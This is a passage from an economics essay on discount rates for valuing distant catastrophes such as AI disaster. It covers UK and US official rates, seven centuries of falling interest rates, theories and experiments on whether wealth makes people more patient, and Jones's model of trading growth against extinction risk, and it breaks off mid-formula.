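Ministers have adopted the new, lower headline rate of 3%. Preetika Parashuraman of Reuters reported the planned cut on 4 September 2026, and the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the October Budget. The online edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) has included the new approach to discounting since 28 October. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and agreed to review the rate every five years. The final rules may therefore differ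 from the review in places.

### The American rates

In the United States, the rate depends on the kind of decision. For regulations, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in Circular A-4 (September 2003) to discount costs and benefits at 3% and, separately, at 7%. The 3% was roughly what long-term government bonds had paid after inflation, and the 7% was an estimate of what private capital earned before tax. For rules with important effects on later generations, agencies could add a calculation at a lower but positive rate.

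OMB replaced both rates with a single rate of 2% in November 2023. It averaged the real yield on ten-year government bonds over the previous thirty years and adjusted the result slightly upward because of the way it measured inflation. The method was much the same as before, but it gave a lower rate because bond yields had fallen since 2003. OMB also provided lower rates for effects in the distant future.

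On 31 January 2025, President Trump directed OMB in Executive Order 14192 to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. This replaced the 2% rate for regulations with the earlier rates of 3% and 7%.

OMB still publishes rates close to 2% for narrower purposes. In a memorandum of 6 March 2026, *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026), OMB director Russell Vought listed real rates from 1.1% for three-year projects to 2% for those lasting twenty or thirty years. Agencies may use the thirty-year rate for anything longer. The rates apply when an agency decides whether to lease or buy, or looks for the cheapest way to reach a given goal, but not to regulatory analysis or benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

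An agency comparing the costs of two secure data centres could therefore discount them at 2%, but it would have to use 3% and 7% to judge a regulation requiring companies to build one. The higher rates apply when the agency is deciding whether to prevent a distant catastrophe, and they make that catastrophe look much less important.

### One loss under each set of rules

This table shows the present value of a future loss of 1,000 units that is certain to occur. The units are inflation-adjusted money, except in the row for health and life, where they are life-years.

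| Rules | Rate | Loss in 20 years | Loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK standard, until October 2026 | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | 503 | 51 |
| UK health and life, until October 2026 | 1.5%, falling to 1.071% | 742 | 276 |
| UK review, standard projects | 3%, falling to 2.25% | 554 | 78 |
| UK review, social insurance | 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | 742 | 339 |
| US regulations, 2003 circular, lower rate | 3% | 554 | 52 |
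| US regulations, 2003 circular, higher rate | 7% | 258 | 1 |
| US regulations, 2023 circular | 2%, held constant | 673 | 138 |
| US cost comparisons, 2026 | 2% | 673 | 138 |

The highest value is about three times the lowest for a loss 20 years away, and almost 300 times the lowest for a loss 100 years away. An American agency that applied both of its rates to a regulation against a distant AI disaster could easily find the regulation well worth its cost at 3% and nearly worthless at 7%.

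None of the rates in the Treasury's February 2026 guidance, the British review or Vought's memorandum is specific to AI risk, but these documents cover only two governments, and others may have such a rate. Under the review's proposals, how officials classify an AI programme would matter more than the recent cut in the headline rate. The cut raises the value of a loss in 100 years from 51 to 78, while classifying the programme as social insurance would raise it to 339.

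## Whether seven centuries of falling interest rates show growing patience

The bond yields behind the American rate of 2% had fallen since 2003, but interest rates have been falling for much longer. In the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, European states borrowed at about 11% a year after inflation, while the leading economies have paid about 1% over the past century. Lenders charge interest partly as compensation for waiting. If that part fell because people became more patient, then δ has been shrinking for seven hundred years, while the world also became rich.

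### The loans behind the series

Most of the evidence comes from the financial historian Paul Schmelzing, who collected 16,479 interest rates on long-term government debt, most of them from before 1850. His data cover Italy, Spain, Holland, France, Germany and the UK, with the United States added from 1790 and Japan from 1870. He then worked with two economists to test the series for a trend, and they published the results in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2022).

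Schmelzing used only voluntary loans of at least two years, and the average loan before 1830 ran for about thirteen years. He excluded 339 forced loans, such as the one the Holy Roman Emperor demanded from German cities in 1361 at 0%. Including them would have overstated the lenders' patience.

A real interest rate is the nominal rate minus the inflation that lenders expected. Nobody recorded those expectations in 1361, so Rogoff and colleagues estimated them with a weighted average of inflation over the previous seven years, giving 33% of the weight to the most recent year, 23% to the one before, and so on down to 3%. If a loan paid 8%, and prices had risen by 3% in the last year and 1% in each of the six before, expected inflation would be about 1.7% and the real rate about 6.3%.

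In the 2022 version of the paper, the average real interest rate across the eight countries, weighted by the size of their economies, fell by 0.016 percentage points a year, or 1.6 points a century. In the July 2023 revision, the decline is just over 1.7 points a century.

The early figures are rough. Where Schmelzing had no loan for a year, he drew a straight line between the nearest known rates. Such gaps are fairly common for Britain before 1650 and the Netherlands between 1330 and 1470. Most of the early figures are rates that states promised when they borrowed, which may differ from what lenders expected to get back.

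### A trend that rates return to

A long fall in interest rates could be due to chance. If every war or financial panic shifts the rate permanently, the rate follows a random walk, and a few large shocks in the same direction can look like a trend. Alternatively, the rate may be "trend stationary", meaning it returns to a steadily falling line after each shock. Earlier studies, which mostly used between 50 and 150 years of data, could rarely rule out a random walk.

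With seven centuries of data, Rogoff and colleagues rejected the random walk for the average and for each of the eight countries. Their simulations suggest that they could do so because the record was so long. In artificial data designed to return to a trend, the test detected the return 63% of the time with 50 years of data, 88% with 75 and almost always with 700. Dropping the first two centuries, where most of the gaps are, did not change the result. Half of any departure from the trend usually disappeared within one to three years, but this took about seven years in the period from 1914 to 1980.

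They also looked for breaks, or changes in the level or slope of the trend. A test that allows a break at any date found none in the average. A second test, applied to five dates that historians consider important, found evidence of breaks at the Black Death in 1349 and in 1557, when Spain, France and the Dutch States General all defaulted. The evidence was weaker for 1914 and 1981, which many economists treat as turning points. In a column for the policy site VoxEU, the three researchers add that they found no break around 1694, after England's Glorious Revolution had supposedly made the government's promises to its creditors more credible.

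The trend does not show up in the last 150 years taken alone, according to *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective*, a summary of the research by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The decline may still have continued, because at 1.7 percentage points a century it would have lowered rates by about 2.5 points in that time, which two world wars and the inflation of the 1970s could easily hide. But most of these countries became rich during those 150 years, so the series is least informative about the period that matters most for whether wealth lowers the rate.

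### Why growth makes the fall harder to explain

Growth per person was close to zero for most of these seven centuries and rose sharply after 1800. Under the Ramsey rule, interest rates should then have risen, but they kept falling.

The table uses the period averages that Rogoff and colleagues report. Growth per person is output growth minus population growth, and the last column shows what the Ramsey rule leaves for δ and h if η is 1.

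| Period | Real interest rate | Growth per person | Left for δ + h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1318–1500 | 11.17% | 0.31% | 10.86% |
| 1500–1800 | 5.87% | 0.19% | 5.68% |
| 1800–1914 | 3.67% | 1.05% | 2.62% |
| 1914–2021 | 1.14% | 2.18% | −1.04% |

Read literally, the last row means that people now care more about their future welfare than their present welfare. Much more likely, something other than patience has pushed government bond rates down, and it may have lowered them in earlier centuries too.

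In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024) conclude that population and productivity "do not represent convincing drivers" of real rates over long periods. They compared movements lasting more than a century and found that interest rates had a correlation of about −0.45 with both output growth and population growth. The 90% ranges run from −0.85 to slightly above zero. The data count strongly against the usual view that growth and interest rates rise and fall together in the long run, but they don't establish that growth lowers interest rates. Growth and interest rates did move together in the most recent decades, which is probably why so many economists expect them to.

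### How patience could spread through families

In *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, Stefanski and Trew (2023) give the most developed argument that patience explains the fall. They start from the observations that some people are more patient than others, that children tend to resemble their parents in patience, and that patient people have more children. If all three held for centuries, patient families would have become a larger share of the population.

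The evidence for the link with children is the weakest. Stefanski and Trew cite studies of families in Bangladesh and women in Indian villages, and add their own analysis of a German survey in which people rated their patience from 0 to 10. Among those aged 18 to 40, each extra point of patience was associated with about 0.02 more children, after controlling for income, age and marital status. The most patient people would therefore have about 0.2 more children than the least patient.

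In their model, parents divide their income between their own consumption, raising children and wealth to pass on. Children are partly an investment in the future, so more patient parents have more of them. Each family line has its own discount factor for welfare one generation (25 years) later, and its share of the population grows in proportion to that factor. Suppose two almost equally patient families have factors of 0.22 and 0.20, which correspond to discount rates of 6.2% and 6.6% a year. The more patient family would grow by 10% relative to the other each generation, so its relative size would increase fourteenfold over the 28 generations from 1300 to 2000.

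Nobody measured patience in 1300, so Stefanski and Trew work backwards from the present. They take the modern spread of patience from an experiment in Denmark and a worldwide survey of preferences, and the modern average from the long-run return on shares, 6.3% a year. They calculate which mix of 10,000 family lines in 1300 would have produced today's population. In the simplest version of the model, the average discount factor implies a discount rate of about 13.7% a year in 1300 and 6.3% in 2000.

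To isolate the effect of selection, they compare this model with one in which everybody is equally patient. They also build two fuller versions that match historical growth in income and population, one of which lets people save more as they live longer. With growth but no selection, the interest rate rises by more than two percentage points between 1300 and 2000, but it falls by more than six when selection is included.

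The share of the historical fall that selection reproduces depends on how one measures the fall. The ranges below cover all three versions of the model.

| Measure of the fall | Historical data | Due to selection in the model |
|---|---|---|
| From 1325 to 2000 | 6.8 points | 6.6 to 7.7 points |
| Along a fitted trend line | 10.9 points | 6.4 to 7.3 points |
| From the highest rate to the lowest | 13.7 points | 7.4 to 9.2 points |

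Selection reproduces the whole fall in interest rates if only the first and last dates are compared, but the other measures leave between a third and almost half of it unexplained. In the abstract of their published article, Stefanski and Trew (2024) write that "selection alone is the key" to the decline, a stronger claim than these figures support.

Two pieces of outside evidence fit the model. English wills from 1585 to 1638 show that richer fathers left more surviving children, and the share of output that England invested rose over the centuries, roughly as the model predicts until about 1800. But neither measures patience, and wealth could help children survive even if their parents were impatient.

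Several assumptions are doubtful. The model takes its average from the return on shares but sets out to explain the return on government debt, which is much lower. Stefanski and Trew get round this by setting both series to zero in 2000, so they test only the change in rates and not their level. They also assume that people could choose how many children to raise, while historians still argue over whether couples controlled births before the nineteenth century. (Stefanski and Trew reply that differences in how many children survived would have the same effect.)

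The most important assumption is that children inherit their parents' patience exactly. Stefanski and Trew show that random errors in either direction would speed up selection, because the few children who turn out unusually patient have large families. They also argue that a tendency for children to drift back towards the average would have to be very strong to cancel selection, but it could greatly slow selection without cancelling it. If children kept only a third of their parents' difference from the average, average patience would rise about a third as fast each generation, and most of the fall in interest rates would need another explanation.

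### Selection does not mean that wealth creates patience

In this model, patient families save more, so they end up with more wealth and more descendants. Becoming richer does not make anyone more patient. If every household in 1500 had received twice as much land, each would have been as patient as before.

The economists Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan proposed in 1997 that wealth makes people more patient. Stefanski and Trew reject this as an explanation of the long decline because average real rates almost halved between the period before 1500 and the three centuries after it, when most people were still poor. That is a good objection, though incomes weren't flat everywhere. Rogoff and colleagues report that Dutch income per person rose by 82% in the sixteenth century, and that income per person across their sample rose by 29% between 1500 and 1700. Wealth may also have had some effect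 after 1800, when incomes grew much faster.

Selection is slow, and it slows further as the least patient families become rare. In the simplest version of the model, it lowers the average discount rate by only about 0.3 percentage points between 2000 and 2100. A sudden economic boom would not speed this up unless it also changed which families had the most children. So even if Stefanski and Trew are right about the past, their theory gives no reason to expect a burst of growth to make people discount the future less.

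### Explanations that leave patience unchanged

Rogoff and colleagues list rising patience as one possible reason rates fell, alongside safer debt, easier trading and greater inequality, but they don't claim to know the cause.

**Default.** Suppose a lender wants 4% a year on a safe loan. If she thinks a king has a 6% chance each year of repaying nothing, she has to charge him about 10.6%. If kings become reliable, the rate falls to 4% while her δ stays the same. Rogoff and colleagues suggest that default risk probably declined, partly because governments debased their coins less often, although inflation has been a greater danger to lenders since 1914.

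Stefanski and Trew answer that Schmelzing also built a series from the safest borrower of each era, starting with Venice and Genoa and ending with the United States. None of this debt defaulted, and its real return fell too. But a Venetian lender in 1400 could not know that the debt would not default, and would have charged for the risk. Stefanski and Trew also argue that default raises the return lenders require only if it tends to happen in hard times. This is true of the return lenders expect to receive, but most of the early figures are promised rates, which also have to cover expected losses, whenever they occur.

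Land is a better test of patience than loans to kings, since a landowner doesn't depend on a king repaying his debts. Stefanski and Trew cite the economic historian Gregory Clark, who found that the return on English land fell from around 10% in the thirteenth century to 1% or 2% today, although the risk of expropriation hardly changed. This is probably the strongest evidence that something besides safety was involved. If Clark understated how much safer land became, owners may have accepted lower returns in exchange for security, which again wouldn't be evidence about δ. Buyers would also have accepted a lower rent relative to the price if they expected rents to rise.

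Deeper credit markets could explain part of the fall in interest rates, because a lender will take less interest on a bond she can sell tomorrow than on a private loan she is stuck with for ten years. They can't explain all of it, because some early markets were already active. In 1434, Venetians traded government debt with a face value of more than 28% of the city's yearly output. Better markets could also have lowered rates by connecting borrowers to more patient lenders. The interest rate would then reflect the δ of different people, without anyone having become more patient.

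People who expect to live longer have more reason to save, which could lower interest rates. But life expectancy was roughly flat until the nineteenth century, so it can't account for the earlier fall in rates. In the version of Stefanski and Trew's model that includes longer lives but no selection, the rate falls by only 0.6 percentage points over the seven centuries. A lower risk of individual death also changes neither δ nor h.

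Greater demand for safe bonds lowers their return without lowering δ. Sixteenth-century Dutch households bought more long-term annuities when plague or war threatened, and savers today also accept low returns on assets they trust in a crisis. Inequality could also lower returns, because rich people save a larger share of their income. Rogoff and colleagues note that inequality probably rose in these economies between about 1450 and 1914, though its link with interest rates is less consistent before and after that period. Stefanski and Trew doubt that fear of hard times explains the long trend, because consumption seems to have become steadier over the centuries, which should have raised safe rates.

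The contribution of each of these is hard to estimate. Default and illiquidity could account for several percentage points of the medieval rate, while Clark's land returns are consistent with some growth in patience as well. But growing patience can't explain the whole fall unless δ is now negative, which nobody in this debate believes.

### Short-term rates, and where rates stand in 2026

The same three researchers later studied short-term interest rates in *Rethinking Short-Term Real Interest Rates and Term Spreads Using Very Long-Run Data* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2025), and again found a stable trend, few breaks and fairly quick returns to trend. They dispute the common view that the 2008 financial crisis permanently lowered r*, the real rate at which an economy can run at full capacity without inflation speeding up or slowing down. In a more tentative 2024 version, they noted how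 little data had accumulated since the pandemic.

Long-term rates have risen considerably since the years after the crisis. According to the VoxEU column, the yield on ten-year inflation-linked American bonds averaged close to zero from 2012 to 2021 and had passed 1.5% by late 2022. In the first half of 2026, official figures put long-term real rates at around 2% in both the United States and Britain.

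These rates look high against the long trend. A straight line that passes through the seven-century average and falls by 1.7 percentage points a century would be close to zero by 2026. The comparison is rough, because Rogoff and colleagues subtract past inflation, while inflation-linked bonds protect buyers against future inflation. On their measure, rates in 2022 were still below trend. They also accept that the line can't keep falling indefinitely, since it would be far below zero after another two centuries. They suggest that it may eventually level off. If rates stay near 2% for many years, either the trend has flattened or something new, such as expected growth from AI, is keeping them above it.

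### From lenders to later generations

Low real interest rates are some evidence that lenders are fairly patient about their own future welfare. A person who discounted her future welfare at 5% a year would not lend at 2% unless she expected to be poorer later or badly wanted a safe place for her money.

Falling interest rates are poor evidence of concern for people in the distant future. The average loan in Schmelzing's early data lasted about thirteen years, and the lender or her heirs expected to collect the money. High rates don't show indifference to future generations either. In 1248, when German land and rent charges returned 10% or 11% a year, the clergy of Cologne began a cathedral that builders finished in 1880.

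Even if selection explains as much of the fall as Stefanski and Trew believe, the resulting discount rates are still far too high for the distant future to matter. In the simplest version of their model, a loss of 1,000 units of welfare 100 years away would have counted as 0.003 units in 1300 and counts as about 2 now. It would count as 607 at 0.5%, the median δ among the economists Drupp and colleagues surveyed.

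The model treats patience as concern for one's descendants as well as oneself, and extinction would end every family line. The rise in patience matters much more for a catastrophe that is close. For an AI catastrophe 20 years away, it would increase the present value of 1,000 units of lost welfare from 77 to 292.

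## Whether wealth makes people more patient

Stefanski and Trew argue that interest rates fell because patient families became more numerous. In their explanation, wealth doesn't make anyone more patient. A rival theory holds that it does. If that theory is right, economic growth lowers δ itself.

### Paying to picture the future

Becker and Mulligan (1997), in *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference*, treated patience as something people can acquire by spending time or money. People neglect the future partly because they find it hard to imagine. A 30-year-old could make her old age more vivid by working through a pension forecast or spending more time with elderly relatives. Either would leave her with less to enjoy now, but her future welfare would count for more in her decisions.

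A simplified version with two periods shows why the rich should make more of this effort. Suppose that a person has an income of y, spends S of it on picturing the future, and expects future welfare of U. She gives that welfare a weight of D(S), which rises with S, though each extra pound raises it by less. She chooses S to maximise u(y − S) + D(S) × U, so she keeps spending until

D′(S) × U = u′(y − S)

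The left side is her gain from the last pound she spends on making the future more vivid, and the right side is the enjoyment that pound would have bought today. Wealth raises the left side because a rich person has a better future to look forward to, and lowers the right side because giving up a pound of spending today matters little to her.

For example, suppose the effort reduces present welfare by 3 units and raises the weight on next year from 0.90 to 0.95, which lowers δ from about 11% to 5%. Someone whose next year is worth 40 units would gain only 2, so she doesn't make the effort, but someone whose next year is worth 100 units would gain 5, so she does.

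Becker and Mulligan also apply their model to mortality, addiction and uncertainty. In the model, anything that makes the future shorter or worse reduces the gain from picturing it. People who expected AI to kill everyone would therefore have less reason to keep δ low, as well as adding h to their discount rate.

The theory predicts that rich people will be more patient than poor people, but so does the ordinary view that patient people save more and get rich. Two of the theory's other predictions distinguish it better from that view. People should become more patient when they get richer for reasons unconnected with their own choices, and when they get help imagining the future, even if their income stays the same.

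### Patience and income around the world

The largest source of evidence is the Global Preference Survey, which Armin Falk, Anke Becker and colleagues presented in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018). The polling company Gallup conducted it in 2012, interviewing representative samples of 80,000 people in all, from 76 countries that contain about 90% of the world's population.

Each respondent made five hypothetical choices between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months, assuming no inflation. The later payment rose or fell after each answer, to find the smallest amount that would persuade the person to wait. The payment today was 100 euros and the later one went up to about 215 euros, but the researchers scaled these sums to typical incomes in each country. Respondents also rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to give up something today to benefit more later. The choices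 make up 71% of the final score and the rating 29%, because those weights best predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money.

The most patient populations live mainly in Europe and the English-speaking countries. *Patience and Comparative Development* (Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same survey and finds that average patience alone statistically accounts for about 39% of the differences in (log) income per person between countries. The association also holds within countries but is far smaller.

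| Comparison | Income that goes with one standard deviation more patience |
|---|---|
| Between countries, allowing for geography, climate and other background factors | 5.6 times as high |
| Between regions of the same country | 19% higher |
| Between people in the same country | 5% higher |

The standard deviation here measures the spread among individuals, who differ much more than countries do. A country whose average patience is above the world's by a typical amount (0.37 of that standard deviation) would be about 1.9 times as rich as a country with average patience.

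Measurement error could explain part of the contrast in the table, since a few questions measure one person's patience badly but a thousand people's average fairly well. It probably can't explain most of it. Sunde and colleagues calculate that the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions would have to be only 0.02, while repeated tests of such preferences usually give nearly 0.6.

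They suggest instead that patience brings greater benefits when a whole population is patient. Patient people study and save, and educated workers and plentiful capital make each other more productive. In their model, patience therefore causes wealth, and its effect grows with the size of the group.

The same table also fits the opposite explanation. If living in a rich, well-run country makes it safe for everyone to wait, patience will differ greatly between countries but only slightly between rich and poor people in the same town. When Sunde and colleagues controlled for property rights and democracy, the income difference associated with one standard deviation of patience fell from about sixfold to about twofold. Patience is also correlated with faster growth since the Second World War, but most of that growth happened before anyone measured patience.

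One of the tests by Sunde and colleagues bears directly on Becker and Mulligan's theory. Oil can make a country rich even if its people aren't patient, so if wealth caused patience, oil producers should have unusually patient populations. The study found almost no correlation (−0.04) between oil production per person and patience. This counts against a strong and general effect of wealth, though in many countries ordinary households see little of the oil money. Sunde and colleagues say the result doesn't rule out an effect of income on patience.

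### Patient Danes and their bank balances

*Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) links patience to official Danish records of what people own. The researchers invited 27,613 people who had lived in Copenhagen as children, and 3,620 of them, aged about 37 on average, completed an online experiment in February 2015. Each participant had ten blocks of points, worth about $4 a block, that would pay out in 8 weeks. In five separate choices, participants could delay some or all of the blocks by another 8 weeks for a return of between 5% and 25%.

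Epper and colleagues found that the most patient third of the people they studied ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in the wealth distribution for their age than the least patient third, and owned about $33,000 more on average. The gap in rank had been steady since 2001. Patience predicted wealth rank about as well as education did, and half as well as parental wealth. Three-quarters of the association remained after they controlled for 70 other characteristics, including income, schooling and parents' wealth, which suggests that patient people are richer largely because they save more.

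Wealth might still have made these people patient, so Epper and colleagues turned to an older survey, in which 2,548 Danes aged 18 to 21 answered questions about their patience around 1973. Those who gave more patient answers were wealthier three decades later. Money they had not yet made could not have influenced those answers, but a comfortable childhood could have. The Danish records are good evidence that patience leads to wealth, though wealth could also make people more patient.

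### When a tight budget looks like impatience

Suppose a woman has £10 a day to live on this week, will have £40 a day next week, and can't borrow. With an η of 1, an extra pound does her four times as much good this week as next, so she would refuse less than £4 next week in place of £1 today, even if her δ were zero. Her choice reflects the whole Ramsey rule applied to her own consumption, and nearly all of her discount rate comes from the growth term.

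Dean and Sautmann (2020) analyse this problem in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences* and show that easy credit creates a different one. In their example, two people each have an income of 3 now and 3 later, and can borrow or save at zero interest. One gives later welfare full weight and consumes 3 in each period. The other gives it half weight, so she borrows 1 and consumes 4 now and 2 later. If they are offered a small sum now or a slightly larger one later, both should take the larger sum. Either can borrow against it, so their answers reflect the interest rate they face and not how patient they are.

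Dean and Sautmann followed 1,013 poor households in Bamako, Mali, for three weeks to find out how much a tight budget affects choices between money now and money later. Each week, the head of the household chose between 300 francs (about 60 cents) in a week and various sums immediately. On average, their choices implied that money today was worth more than four and a half times as much as money next week.

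The same household's answers also changed with its finances. Receiving an extra $100 from a source largely outside its control, such as someone repaying it a loan, lowered the ratio by about 0.4. An illness, theft or damaged house raised it by about 0.3. Such events are unlikely to change people's underlying patience, so the experiment partly measured how badly they needed cash at the time. However, these changes are small compared with the ratio itself, and they don't show how much of it comes from being short of money all the time.

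The correlation between income and patience is harder to interpret since a poor person may look impatient because she can't borrow. Growth would then make her look more patient without lowering her δ. To address this, Sunde and colleagues used only the patience of the richest fifth in each country, and they still found a strong association with national income. In Denmark, the link between patience and wealth was strong among people with ready savings and close to zero among those without, so a lack of credit can't explain it there.

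The Danish figures also imply an average discount rate of 39% to 51% a year, even though most people in Denmark can borrow for much less. Participants probably treated the experiment as separate from the rest of their finances. Their answers may still rank them correctly from most to least patient, but the rates themselves are not a sound estimate of δ. At 39%, a loss of 1,000 units in 20 years would count the same as a loss of 1.4 units today.

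### Experiments that change people's circumstances

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deciding at random who becomes richer. Haushofer and Fehr (2019), in *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates*, did this on a small scale with 148 male students in Zurich. Some began with 1,000 points and others with 100, and all earned additional points by counting zeros in tables for about half an hour. Then some of the rich students unexpectedly lost about 919 points, worth 13 Swiss francs, and some of the poor ones gained the same amount. Those who lost money ended with the same average income as those who had been poor throughout, so any difference between the two groups must come from the loss, not their current income.

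The students then chose between 30 francs later and a smaller sum sooner. This table shows the sooner sum they considered as good as the later 30 francs, so a higher figure means more patience.

| Group | Tomorrow, or a wait of 6 or 12 months | In 6 months, or in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Poor throughout | 19.43 | 23.68 |
| Rich, then lost money | 16.43 | 22.26 |
| Rich throughout | 18.17 | 21.42 |
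| Poor, then gained money | 19.23 | 24.41 |

Losing money made students more eager for cash tomorrow than students who had been poor throughout. It had no clear effect on choices between two distant dates, which are the better guide to long-run discounting. Students who gained money were more patient about the distant dates than those who had been rich throughout, but this result fell just short of statistical significance when Haushofer and Fehr estimated it another way. With so few students and several comparisons, both effects could easily be smaller than they look.

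The most relevant comparison for Becker and Mulligan is between students who were rich throughout and those who were poor throughout. Haushofer and Fehr found no significant difference in patience between these groups, though the table shows the rich students as slightly less patient. But a 13-franc advantage for one afternoon hardly improves anyone's future, so this is a weak test of whether lasting wealth affects patience.

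Evidence from outside the laboratory concerns larger changes, but it is harder to rule out tight budgets as the explanation for people's choices. Haushofer and Fehr cite studies from Vietnam and Ethiopia in which people who had lost income to drought made less patient choices, but they may have done so because they needed food. The wider evidence is mixed, with Dean and Sautmann listing five studies that find a link between people's finances and their measured patience, and three that don't.

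*The Effect of Saving on Risk Attitudes and Intertemporal Choices* (Carvalho, Prina and Sydnor, 2015) reports a field experiment with 1,236 poor households in Nepal, about half of which won the offer of a bank account in a public lottery. A year later, 82% of the winners had an account, and the typical balance was a little over a third of a week's income. In a hypothetical choice between 300 rupees in one month and 330 in two, about 56% of the winners would wait, compared with 50% of the others. The winners also seemed slightly more patient in choices with real money, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. The yearly discount rate estimated from those real-money choices was two percentage points higher for the winners, also with a wide margin of error.

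Even if the accounts did make the women who held them more willing to wait, Becker and Mulligan's mechanism is only one possible reason. Saving regularly may have helped the women picture the future, or having a small reserve may have made them less desperate for cash.

Lessons about money are a cleaner test of whether people can learn to picture the future, because the lessons don't have to make anyone richer first. *Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention?* (Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch, 2022) combined nine randomised experiments, most of them with children or teenagers. The lessons reduced impatience by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero. As a rough comparison, that is about a fifth of the typical difference between countries in the Global Preference Survey.

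The average combines very different effects at different ages. The strongest effect, which lasted almost three years, came from a programme of about 16 hours for Turkish primary-school children. Kaiser and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 1,217 people aged 16 to 82 in rural Uganda, where a random half of the villages received a day's training in budgeting, saving and borrowing. Fifteen months later, adults in the trained villages were no more patient than those in the other villages, but young people were considerably more patient than their peers there.

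If patience forms mainly in youth, wealth could still increase it by paying for better schools or more secure childhoods. That effect would take decades to spread through a population. A country that doubled its income in five years would have mostly the same adults, and they would be about as patient as before.

### From one's own money to other people's lives

All of these experiments and surveys concern money that respondents would receive themselves within about a year, so they don't measure how respondents value the lives of later generations.

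For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), the economists Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney surveyed about 3,000 American households on whether a programme should save some lives now or more later. The median respondent considered saving one person today as good as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years.

These answers imply a discount rate of 7.4% a year over 25 years and 3.9% over a century. At a constant rate, if six lives in 25 years equalled one today, it would take 6⁴, or 1,296, lives in 100 years to equal one today. The public therefore discounted distant lives at a falling rate, but still much more heavily than the British Treasury did. At the Treasury's old starting rate for health, 1.5%, between four and five lives in 100 years would equal one today.

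The 45-to-1 ratio probably overstates how much people discount the lives of later generations. Some respondents expected future technology to save the later victims anyway, so they could doubt that the programme was needed without valuing those victims less.

In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), the psychologist Shane Frederick showed that different ways of asking the question produce very different discount rates for lives. When he asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one a century later, most considered them equally bad. The different rates are not necessarily inconsistent, because a person may believe that both deaths are equally bad and still want the government to deal with the imminent one first. But δ is about how bad the deaths are, so Frederick's direct comparison is closer to what a planner needs. It suggests that many people's δ for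 other people's lives is near zero.

Neither survey compares rich countries with poor ones, and there is little evidence on that. The Global Preference Survey measured altruism using a hypothetical donation and people's stated willingness to give to good causes. Sunde and colleagues found no reliable link between a country's altruism and its income once they controlled for patience and other preferences. People in rich countries are more willing to wait for their own money, but they don't seem more generous. But the questions didn't cover future generations, and a person might treat a good cause today differently from one in the next century.

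Willingness to pay to prevent climate change is a closer test, because much of the benefit goes to people not yet born. The economist Peter Andre and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of these, 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, but people in richer countries were generally less willing. Many poorer countries are already hot and expect worse harm within their citizens' own lifetimes, so part of their willingness is self-protection. Still, if wealth greatly increased concern for later generations, people in richer countries should have been more willing to pay.

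## Whether richer societies pay more for survival

Even if wealth doesn't make people more patient, a richer society may give up more to avoid extinction. But growth raises the consumption discount rate, which reduces what a future loss is worth in today's money. These two effects cancel out when people lose their lives and not just their income.

### Why the growth term cancels

Suppose that humanity would become extinct in year T. Let U(T) be the welfare that people would otherwise have had from then on, as someone living in year T would value it. To turn this into money, an economist divides it by u′(c(T)), the good that one extra unit of consumption does in year T. Survival is then worth

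U(T) / u′(c(T))

units of that year's consumption. The price rises as people get richer, because each unit they give up matters less to them.

The Ramsey rule converts consumption in year T into consumption today by multiplying it by

e^(−(δ + h)T) × u′(c(T)) / u′(c(0))

The fraction on the right is the growth term, which equals e^(−ηgT) when consumption grows steadily. Multiplying the price by this factor removes u′(c(T)), which divides the first expression and multiplies the second. The present value of survival is therefore

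e^(−(δ + h)T) × U(T) / u′(c(0))

Only δ and h discount the loss, and h still excludes any risk that the decision changes. Growth affects U(T), because richer people have somewhat better lives, but it doesn't reduce the weight given to their deaths.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times their yearly consumption. For example, if c is yearly consumption per person and today's level is 1, a year of life today is worth 6. At 2% growth, c reaches 4 in 70 years. A year's welfare is 6 + ln c if η is 1 and 7 − 1/c if η is 2, so today's welfare is 6 in both cases.

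| Value in units of today's yearly consumption | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A year of life lost today | 6 | 6 |
| A year of life lost in 70 years, at that year's price | 29.5 | 108 |
| The same, after the growth term (divide by 4 or 16) | 7.4 | 6.75 |
| The same, after a further 0.6% a year for δ + h | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Six units of consumption lost in 70 years, after the growth term | 1.5 | 0.4 |

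The price of a year of life rises about fivefold if η is 1 and eighteenfold if η is 2, which slightly more than offsets the growth term. But six units of lost consumption are still six units in year 70, so nothing offsets the growth term and they lose most of their value.

The example also supports Freeman and Groom's method, in which the price of a life-year grows at about ηg. In the example, the price grows slightly faster than that, at 2.3% a year instead of 2% if η is 1, and at 4.2% instead of 4% if η is 2.

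A society will pay much more for safety once it is rich. The average person in the example would give up about 6% of a year's consumption today to avoid a 1% chance of losing this year of life. Someone four times as rich would give up 7% of theirs if η is 1 and 21% if η is 2.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that standard growth models predict a gradual shift in priorities from growth to safety, and that this prediction seems consistent with the data. The climate survey by Andre and colleagues suggests the opposite.

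### Trading growth against extinction

Jones uses the value of a year of life to ask how much extinction risk people should accept in return for growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The growth and the risk all arrive at once, and if people survive, they keep their higher consumption forever. Society chooses only how many years' worth of AI to use.

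Another year is worthwhile as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

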